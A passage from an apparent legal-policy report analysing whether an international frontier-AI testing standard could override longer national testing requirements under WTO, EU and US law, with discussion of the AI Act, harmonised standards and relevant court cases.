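Even for a product, a duty to test may count as conformity assessment, which falls under Article 5. A government must then base its procedures on relevant international guides, unless it can explain on request why they are inappropriate. Acceptable reasons include national security, safety and fundamental technological problems. The procedure must also be no stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that the product meets the requirements.

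This classification would help a country with longer tests in some respects, because safety and security appear among the reasons it can give. It would hurt a country that follows the standard exactly, because the presumption in Article 2.5 covers only technical regulations. If a statute requires 60 days of testing but sets no requirement that the model must meet, it may not fit either category neatly. (Whether the country must accept a foreign test certificate is a separate question under Article 6.)

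### The weaker duties for services

If access through an API is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead. In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, Soprana concludes that an AI policy falls under the GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services. How much the GATS constrains the policy depends partly on how governments classify AI-powered services.

The GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4. When a country has promised to open a sector to foreign suppliers, Article VI of the GATS forbids it to undermine that promise with technical standards or licensing rules that are, for example, more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. A panel judging compliance must take account of international standards, but only those "applied by that Member". A country that has never adopted the 30-day standard can therefore hardly breach the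 article merely by ignoring it.

A complete ban is more likely to break trade rules than a delay. In *US–Gambling*, decided in 2005, the Appellate Body treated a US ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which broke a US promise to open that market. A law that lets a regulator refuse a model could break the same kind of promise if the country has agreed to open its market for computer services. The country could defend the law under the GATS exceptions for public order and for human life and health, provided it applied the law evenly.

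### National security

A government could also argue that frontier AI is a security matter outside normal trade rules. The WTO's main agreements on goods and services both let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. They allow this only in certain situations, such as when the action relates to military supplies or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

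The United States maintains that each country alone decides when this exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed with this view. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine examined for itself whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and accepted Russia's restrictions. In 2022 panels rejected US security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed.

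A peacetime testing law for all frontier models would be hard to describe as a response to an emergency. The country would probably do better relying on national security as a legitimate objective under the TBT Agreement. That argument doesn't depend on an emergency, though a panel would examine whether the law was necessary. The argument would also be more credible if the tests measured whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons than if they mostly measured biased answers.

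### What happens to a country that loses

A WTO panel can recommend that the losing government bring its law into line with the agreement, but it cannot annul the law. The government normally has no more than 15 months to comply. If it doesn't, the winning government can seek permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on other goods. The retaliation may not exceed the value of the trade lost. For the 60-day law, that might be the earnings foreign developers lost during the extra 30 days. In the EU and the United States, companies generally can't use a WTO ruling to have a domestic law set aside.

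*EC–Hormones* shows that a government can hold out against trade retaliation for years. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year and Canada by C$11.3 million over the European ban on hormone-treated beef. The Europeans kept the ban and later settled by giving hormone-free beef better access to their market. In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, won the right to retaliate against the United States by $21 million a year, which was never likely to change a US law. The same remedy would put much more pressure on a small country if the United States were the complainant.

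A country can sometimes comply with a trade ruling without weakening its law. In *US–Tuna II*, the United States won the argument over the standard but lost because its labelling conditions discriminated against Mexican tuna. It then tightened the conditions for tuna caught in other places, and in 2018 the Appellate Body accepted that this had fixed the problem.

Since 2019, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to avoid the remedy more easily, by appealing to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear appeals. The United States has blocked new appointments to the body, alleging that it overstepped its mandate. Such an appeal sends the ruling "into the void", as the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, puts it in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Without an adopted ruling, the winner can't get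 authorised retaliation. The WTO's director of legal affairs counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian.

In late November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to begin filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members are also discussing, but haven't agreed on, whether to make panel reports final. That would prevent a losing party from blocking a report by appealing to a body that can't hear the appeal.

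Some WTO members have promised not to appeal into the void in disputes with each other. Under their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, arbitrators hear the appeals instead. The arrangement has 61 members and has resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a repost of a WTO announcement. The EU, China and Brazil take part, but the United States doesn't. If China complained about an EU testing law, the case could therefore still end in a binding ruling. If the United States complained about the same law, the EU could appeal into the void, although it would look hypocritical after years of asking others not to.

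A government that wants to punish another country for its AI law may not wait for a trade ruling. Brazil's complaint concerns US tariffs of 25% and 12.5% that followed investigations under the United States' own trade statute. For a country that sells a lot to the United States, the threat of such tariffs is probably more worrying than a TBT complaint, and an international standard would matter only as an argument in the negotiations.

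### Source code and AI clauses in newer trade agreements

Digital trade agreements also limit what regulators may demand to see when testing AI. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, forbids governments from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling the software. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

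This exception may not cover routine testing of every new model before release. A regulator could argue that each test is a specific examination, but a developer could reply that a requirement applied to everyone is a condition of market access, which the clause forbids. The EU-New Zealand trade agreement, in force since 2024, is clearer because it preserves access for regulators and conformity assessment bodies to check legal compliance both before and after a product goes on sale. A country that plans to test frontier models should prefer this wording.

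Many tests don't need the source code, because testers can send a model thousands of requests through an API and record its responses. The clauses matter more when testers want to look inside the model, for example to search for signs of hidden dangerous abilities. Even then, it isn't clear that trained weights count as "source code" or an "algorithm", since the clauses predate the arguments about frontier models.

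China raised the same issue at the WTO when it asked the EU to drop the authorities' access to source code from the draft AI Act. The EU answered that authorities would need to give reasons and would use the access only to check whether high-risk systems complied. Negotiators on the WTO's electronic commerce agreement couldn't agree on source code and left it out. By May 2026, 60 members had agreed to that text, according to Mail & Guardian. The EU and Singapore did include a source-code clause in the digital trade agreement they signed in May 2025.

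Clauses on AI itself require much less. Azevedo cites a database of trade agreements in which, as of 2024, only five agreements had provisions specifically on AI. Singapore was a party to four of them. Most of the five commit the parties to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy and safe AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, also covering technical standards and joint testing. Such cooperation could produce a common standard, but agreeing to cooperate doesn't oblige a country to adopt it.

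Ordinary trade agreements can also include the TBT Agreement's rules. The EU's agreement with Canada incorporates Articles 2 to 6, as Lewik's *Incorporation of the TBT Agreement* shows. If such an agreement has working arbitration that covers these articles, a government could bring an Article 2.4 claim there and avoid the WTO's broken appeal system. Some agreements rule this out. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, incorporates parts of the TBT Agreement but bars claims based only on those parts.

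### The test case under WTO law

Suppose that ISO and IEC publish the 30-day standard and the developer's home government complains about the 60-day statute.

| How a panel classifies the statute | What the country owes the standard | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical regulation for a product | Use it as a basis, unless it is ineffective or inappropriate | Probably lawful if the standard sets a minimum; at real risk if it entitles developers to release after 30 days |
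| Conformity assessment for a product | Use it as a basis, or explain on request why it is inappropriate | Probably lawful if the country can give safety or security reasons for the longer period |
| Rule for an online service | Little or nothing, if the country doesn't apply the standard itself | Probably lawful |

The developer can't lawfully release the model on day 31 under any of these classifications. A complaint takes years, and the statute stays in force in the meantime. If the country lost and refused to change the statute, its exporters of wine or machinery might face new tariffs, but the developer would still have to wait 60 days.

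The country could still lose, for a reason unrelated to the standard, if its law discriminates against foreign developers. It might, for example, set the threshold for "frontier" just above the best model made at home, so that only foreign developers have to wait. In *US–Clove Cigarettes*, also decided in 2012, the United States had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, made mostly in American factories. The Appellate Body found that this was discrimination, even though the law mentioned no country and aimed to protect young people's health. To keep its 60-day wait, a legislature should be able to explain both the threshold and the number of days.

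## How do standards acquire legal force in the European Union?

A standard can affect how a case is decided under EU law, whereas a WTO ruling can only put pressure on a government. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard has this effect only after the European Commission has requested it, checked it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A standard that ISO publishes on its own doesn't have this effect, and neither would one from the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

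The presumption of conformity makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, but it doesn't reduce what the Act requires. The Act itself, not the presumption, stops EU member states from passing most stricter AI laws of their own, and it would do so even if no standards existed.

### From request to presumption

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 require measures including risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but give little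 detail on how to implement them. Standards supply those methods through a five-step process.

1. The Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation, which may decline it. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. It sent the first request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and later revised it.
2. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. It can write its own text or build on one from ISO and IEC.
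3. The national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry". A second, formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a review of substance.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption in Article 40 of the Act applies from then on.

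Some JTC 21 documents do not go through all five steps. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a guide to how the standards fit together, states that it "will not lead to presumption of conformity".

A developer may ignore a harmonised standard, but it then has to show that its own method meets the law. If it follows the standard, a regulator that objects has to explain why that wasn't enough. Under some EU product laws, manufacturers that apply harmonised standards can also assess their own products instead of paying an outside inspector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. To use it, the manufacturer must have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

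### How an ISO text enters EU law

Under the 1991 Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN try to avoid writing the same standard twice. ISO often takes the lead and CEN builds on the result. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, gives the example of logging, the automatic records that a high-risk AI system must keep. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out the technical content. A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the Act and includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's articles. A text drafted largely outside Europe can gain legal effect in the EU, but only after a European body has adopted it and the Commission has cited it.

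JTC 21 doesn't have to adopt ISO and IEC standards. For quality management it produced a new European standard, even though ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, already existed. The international standard is mostly about risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also directs standards writers to take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values and interests, which gives JTC 21 a reason to depart from a text it considers too weak.

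The Commission has further means of control. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, uses documents, observation and ten interviews to examine the Commission's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, the telecoms standards body ETSI, ISO and IEC. It found that the Commission had taken part in AI working groups to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission can also offer or withdraw money and recognition, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that using these powers could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. Readers can't check all of the evidence, because many of the sources would speak only off the record, but the finding fits what the law allows.

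The public can see much less of the process. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, don't follow the request's terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It must also expect no suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that doesn't must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

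Article 41 therefore lets the Commission bypass a standards body that delays or weakens its own standards. This power is less useful if the Commission lacks the technical staff to write the specifications.

### One finished standard and a delayed law

By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently cited only one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as the first of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. According to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and it took legal effect on 14 October.

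Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, says that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. That presumption may be open to challenge, because for high-risk systems Article 40(1) attaches it to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, and Article 17 is in Section 3. However, the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption covering both sections, so a court would probably accept the Commission's reading.

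In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on AI standards that did well in the enquiry. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that comments received during the enquiry would wait for the next edition. A national body could therefore raise a valid objection, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish the first edition unchanged.

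This was too late for the Act's original timetable, under which most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, passed in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals attribute the delay to both the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities needed to enforce the Act.

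The Commission had wanted to go further and have the high-risk rules apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Private committees could then have delayed a public law by working slowly, at least until a final deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. The high-risk rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are still missing.

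The delay is a good example of de facto displacement. The lack of standards gave the legislature a reason to postpone rules it had already passed, even though no standard overrode the Act. Legislators who make a new law depend on future standards should probably decide from the start what happens if nobody finishes them.

The Commission proposed a wider reform of standardisation in October 2026. The reform would cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four and let companies use some interim results to show conformity, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). It would also make more use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute in urgent or very specialised cases. This could become the easiest way for a frontier AI standards body to influence EU law, though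 the body's text would still need EU approval. Parliament and the Council haven't yet agreed to the reform.

### Frontier models and the code of practice

The duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. All providers must meet the duties in Article 53, which include technical documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack. The Act doesn't make them wait a set number of days before release.

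These providers have a code of practice in place of finished standards. Independent experts drafted it under Article 56 with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus's recitals confirm. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Omnibus removed this power because the codes' legal effect was so limited. The Commission must still publish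 its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The code could nevertheless weaken the law in practice if it requires less than the Act and regulators don't look beyond it. The Ombudsman is investigating possible gaps between the two, including on energy reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. In November 2026 a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. In their letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

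The Commission asks questions beyond the code. Uuk also reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and how they changed their practices afterwards. Signing the code didn't exempt either company from supervision under the Act.

### Who can challenge a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard can't narrow the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers, and evidence can rebut it. If a standard on human oversight left out a situation that the Act covers, a developer would still have to meet the Act's requirements in that situation.

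Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised standard under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. They must explain to the Commission why the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference. Withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity, but the standard remains available, so companies could keep following it without the legal benefit.

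Objections of this kind give elected politicians some control, but that control depends heavily on technical knowledge. For example, a parliamentary committee would have to notice that a method for testing robustness was too weak, and then persuade the Commission. Courts provide another check, because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and can interpret them.

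### What the Court of Justice has decided about standards

The Court established this in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* in 2016. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt as filling under the floors. Pyrite made the rock swell, the building cracked, and James Elliott had to pay for repairs. It sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock.

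The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the Commission had requested it, had published its reference and could withdraw it. It also held that the standard did not determine how the Irish court should decide a contract claim. A product could benefit from the presumption under EU law and still fall short of the quality a contract required. An AI developer that followed a harmonised standard would therefore have a useful defence against a regulator, but a customer could still sue.

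If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them without paying. *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided in 2024, arose when two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, which sell their documents. The Court annulled the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission's 2026 reform would put about 3,650 such standards online for free, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*.

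EU lawmakers can also write an ISO standard directly into a law, without asking CEN or CENELEC for a European version. An EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and specifies ISO methods for measuring them. A Dutch youth anti-smoking foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, argued that these methods understate the emissions. The ISO machine leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open, while smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. The foundation wanted the Dutch authorities to test cigarettes with the holes covered.

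In 2022 the Court upheld the directive's reference to ISO methods, although the EU hadn't published those methods in the Official Journal. It held that the methods bind companies that can obtain the official text from a national standards body, but that an unpublished standard can't bind the general public. If the method wasn't enforceable against the foundation, the Dutch court had to consider whether the method in use was suitable for measuring what a cigarette emits when smoked as intended.

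A law that cited an ISO method for testing frontier models would probably work similarly. The large developers could hardly claim that they had no access to the text, so it would bind them. A campaign group might still be able to argue that the method missed the dangers the law was meant to prevent. (The EU also makes international accounting standards compulsory, after approving each one.)

*Fra.bo*, decided in 2012, concerned a private certifier. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. The DVGW, a German association, wrote standards for these fittings and certified them, and German law presumed that fittings it certified met the legal requirements. The DVGW cancelled Fra.bo's certificate after the company failed to supply a positive result from a new 3,000-hour test. The DVGW had also rejected a report from an Italian laboratory that it hadn't approved itself.

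The Court rejected the DVGW's argument that the rules on free movement of goods bind governments but not private associations. Hardly anyone in Germany would buy uncertified fittings, so the DVGW in effect controlled who could enter the market. It therefore had to respect free movement, and the German court had to decide whether its requirements were justified.

Suppose a member state treated any model certified by the planned Standards Authority as lawful, and customers then refused to buy uncertified ones. A small European developer might use *Fra.bo* to challenge an excessive or biased test. *Fra.bo* concerned goods and API access is probably a service, but the Court has applied the rules on services to private rule-makers since a 1974 case about professional cycling. The Standards Authority's private status wouldn't necessarily protect it from review, and review would be more likely if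 a government gave the Authority's certificates legal force.

### Why WTO law rarely helps in an EU court

Companies generally can't use WTO agreements to have an EU law annulled. The Court of Justice gave two reasons in *Portugal v Council* in 1999. First, WTO members can negotiate over a breach, for example by offering compensation while they keep the disputed law, and the EU's institutions would lose that option if EU judges struck the law down. Second, the EU's main trading partners don't let their own courts enforce WTO rules in this way, so European negotiators would be at a disadvantage if EU courts did.

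The same reasoning applies after the EU has lost a case at the WTO. WTO judges ruled against EU rules on banana imports, and the US retaliated with tariffs that affected FIAMM, an Italian battery maker. FIAMM sought damages from the EU, but the Court refused in 2008, leaving the company without a remedy in the EU's courts.

A court can review an EU act against WTO law only if the act was meant to implement a particular WTO obligation or refers expressly to specific WTO provisions. Judges also try to read unclear EU rules in line with the EU's international commitments. A developer could ask for such a reading of a vague testing duty, but probably not if the law clearly specifies 60 days.

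### How the AI Act restricts national AI laws

True pre-emption exists inside the EU. When a national statute conflicts with EU law, national courts must not apply the statute, even if the national parliament passed it after the EU law. The Court of Justice developed this principle of primacy in the 1960s and 1970s. A member state can't avoid primacy by accepting the consequences abroad, as it might after a WTO ruling, because its own judges have to apply EU law.

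Parliament and the Council based the AI Act mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. For the subjects it covers, the Act therefore largely prevents member states from setting stricter rules as well as weaker ones.

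The Act leaves some room for stricter national laws. Member states may protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and may restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more than the Act does. The Act also does not affect their responsibility for national security. None of these exceptions clearly allows a general testing period for commercial frontier models, and the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

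The Act lists harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market among its subjects, and little would remain of a common market for models if each country could add its own delay. A member state could still argue that the recital mentions AI systems and not models, and that the Act leaves the question of waiting periods open. That argument isn't hopeless, since the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on it.

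Italy observed the limit in its 2025 AI law, which states that it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act for AI systems and general-purpose models.

The EU treaty lets a member state ask the Commission for permission to introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation. The state must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that country. A fear that frontier models could help with cyberattacks would hardly qualify, because it is neither an environmental problem nor specific to one country.

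### The test case under EU law

Suppose first that a member state enacted the 60-day statute. The developer can probably release its model lawfully on day 31, because the AI Act displaces the statute. For the same reason, it could have released the model before finishing the 30 days, as long as it met the Act's duties on evaluation and risk. The international standard and the certificate do not affect this result.

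The developer might wait anyway. The national regulator could try to enforce the statute, and a court might refer the question to the Court of Justice, which often takes more than a year to answer. The developer has a simpler defence if the government never notified the Commission of its draft. EU law requires notification of most national technical rules for products and online services, and courts must refuse to apply a rule that should have been notified but wasn't.

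Now suppose that the EU itself amends the Act to require 60 days of independent testing. The developer would have to wait until day 60 in every member state. An ISO standard that the Commission hasn't cited gives no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard of 30 days shouldn't pass the Commission's review, since it would require less than the law. If the Commission cited one by mistake, the developer could ask for a lower fine because it had relied on the citation, but the law would still require 60 days.

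The result could change if the amendment only required "adequate" independent testing. The Commission might then cite a standard that treats 30 days as adequate, and a developer that followed it could normally release on day 31. A regulator would have to show that this particular model needed more testing time. EU legislators who want 60 days should therefore put the number in the Act and let the standards body decide how to run the tests.

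## Could an outside standard displace federal or state law in the United States?

In the United States, an outside standard can reliably displace a state's AI law only if Congress passes a statute giving it that effect. Courts enforce a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, and they have let a president's agreements with other governments override state law only in a small class of cases. A 1994 statute bars companies from using WTO rules against state laws. An outside standard is even less likely to displace a federal law, because Congress can override a treaty or trade agreement by passing a later statute.

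Congress hasn't yet pre-empted the states' frontier AI laws. In December 2026 a bill to do so was before the House, and one of its two authors was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

### Treaties and the bodies they set up

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but a treaty on frontier AI wouldn't necessarily override state law. The Supreme Court has held that a treaty that isn't self-executing can't do so until Congress implements it.

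*Medellín v. Texas*, decided in 2008, concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas for murder. The police hadn't told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and must reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

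The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the international ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. Under the United Nations Charter, each country "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but read the Charter's phrase as a promise of future action by governments that judges could not enforce.

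An AI treaty in which governments "undertake to ensure" that developers pass common tests would probably fail in the same way. Negotiators could instead write a direct rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that hasn't passed them. But two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve the treaty, and the Senate can attach a declaration that it isn't self-executing, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

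A treaty body would also keep updating its tests after the Senate had voted. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered such later decisions in *NRDC v. EPA* in 2006. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had phased out the pesticide methyl bromide but let member countries agree on exemptions for critical uses. They agreed on amounts for the United States and on conditions about using up existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken those terms by allowing too much new production.

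The court held that the members' decisions were political commitments between governments, which US judges couldn't enforce. Treating them as law would have meant that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional problems. It avoided those problems by finding that Congress hadn't handed over that power. The Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress could. Even so, the ruling makes it harder for a treaty body to revise its tests every few months and have US courts enforce each new version.

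Congress could override a self-executing treaty by passing a later statute, because US courts apply whichever is newer when the two conflict. If the Senate approved a treaty with a 30-day testing period and Congress then passed a statute with a 60-day period, courts would enforce the 60 days, although the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

### Agreements that presidents make alone

Presidents also make agreements with other governments without asking the Senate. One of these displaced a California law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The law required insurers to disclose the policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany that a German foundation would pay compensation, and promised to urge courts and state governments to leave the claims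 to it. The agreement had no clause overriding state law, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

*Garamendi* might not support a president's AI agreement in which, say, the United States and Britain both accept 30 days of testing, because in *Medellín* the Court described the earlier cases on executive agreements as a narrow group. Those cases concerned settling claims against foreign governments and nationals, which presidents had long done with Congress's acquiescence. Presidents have no comparable history of setting safety tests by agreement with foreign governments. An appeals court also held in 1953 that a president couldn't use an executive agreement to bypass a federal statute.

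The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force against the states, because President Trump signed it with companies rather than with a foreign government.

### What Congress did about trade agreements

When Congress approved the WTO agreements in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, it provided that a WTO rule has no effect if it conflicts with a federal law. Under the Act, a court may declare a state law invalid for breaching WTO rules only if the federal government sues. The government must prove the breach, and the court can't treat a WTO panel's report as binding. Companies can't bring such a claim or use WTO rules as a defence. The statute that implements the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada has similar provisions.

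A developer could therefore use the WTO duty to use international standards against a state's testing law only by persuading the federal government to sue the state. An administration that dislikes state AI laws might agree, but it would have to show, among other things, that the trade rules on products cover the model and that the standard would achieve the state's aim. It would also have to argue in a US court for a reading of WTO law that other governments could later use against American rules. No administration is known to have brought such a case against a state.

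### How federal agencies adopt private standards

Private standards routinely become part of federal law when agencies choose to use them. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be impractical or inconsistent with other law. Circular A-119, an instruction from the White House budget office, defines such a body as one that is open, balances different interests, follows fair procedures, allows appeals and works by consensus. ISO would have a good case that it meets these conditions. The Standards Authority planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would struggle to meet the balance requirement if the three companies kept control.

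Despite the preference for private standards, Circular A-119 lets a federal agency reject one that doesn't meet its needs. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 requires federal agencies to base their standards on international ones "if appropriate", and lets them depart from those standards for reasons such as national security and human health or safety. The Act doesn't impose this duty on state agencies. It only expresses Congress's view that they shouldn't create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

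To make a private standard compulsory, an agency usually incorporates it by reference in a regulation. The Office of the Federal Register must approve the reference, and its rules limit each approval to one edition. If ISO then revises the standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. An agency could easily be enforcing a test for frontier models that ISO had already replaced. The benefit is that a US official has to decide whether each new edition becomes law.

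An agency can adopt a standard only within the powers Congress has given it. CAISI, for example, could endorse a 30-day standard but couldn't order a developer to follow it.

### How much power Congress can give a private body

Congress could pass a law giving a private standards body more power than this, but the Constitution limits how much. These limits matter particularly for Hassabis's plan because he modelled his proposed body on FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers.

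In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts still ask whether a private body works under a government agency in this way.

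FINRA operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees largely fund this work. The SEC generally must approve FINRA's new rules and can change or delete existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can ask the SEC to review the case afresh and then go to a federal court.

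*Alpine v. FINRA* exposed a weakness in this arrangement. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, of repeatedly violating an order to stop certain practices, and sought to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and would probably have put Alpine out of business in the meantime. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision was probably unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from doing so. It let FINRA continue its case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

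Courts have disagreed more sharply about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. It works under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the 2020 law unconstitutional because the FTC couldn't change the Authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the Authority's rule-making role but still rejected its enforcement role, because it could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. Two months later the Eighth Circuit disagreed and upheld the law.

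In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 decisions of the Fifth and Eighth Circuits and told both courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided three days earlier. In that case, telephone companies pay into a federal fund for services such as rural phone lines. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the charge. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement six to three because the private company only gave advice and the FCC made the decision. The ruling doesn't obviously settle the horseracing dispute, since the private company in the telephone case couldn't punish anyone.

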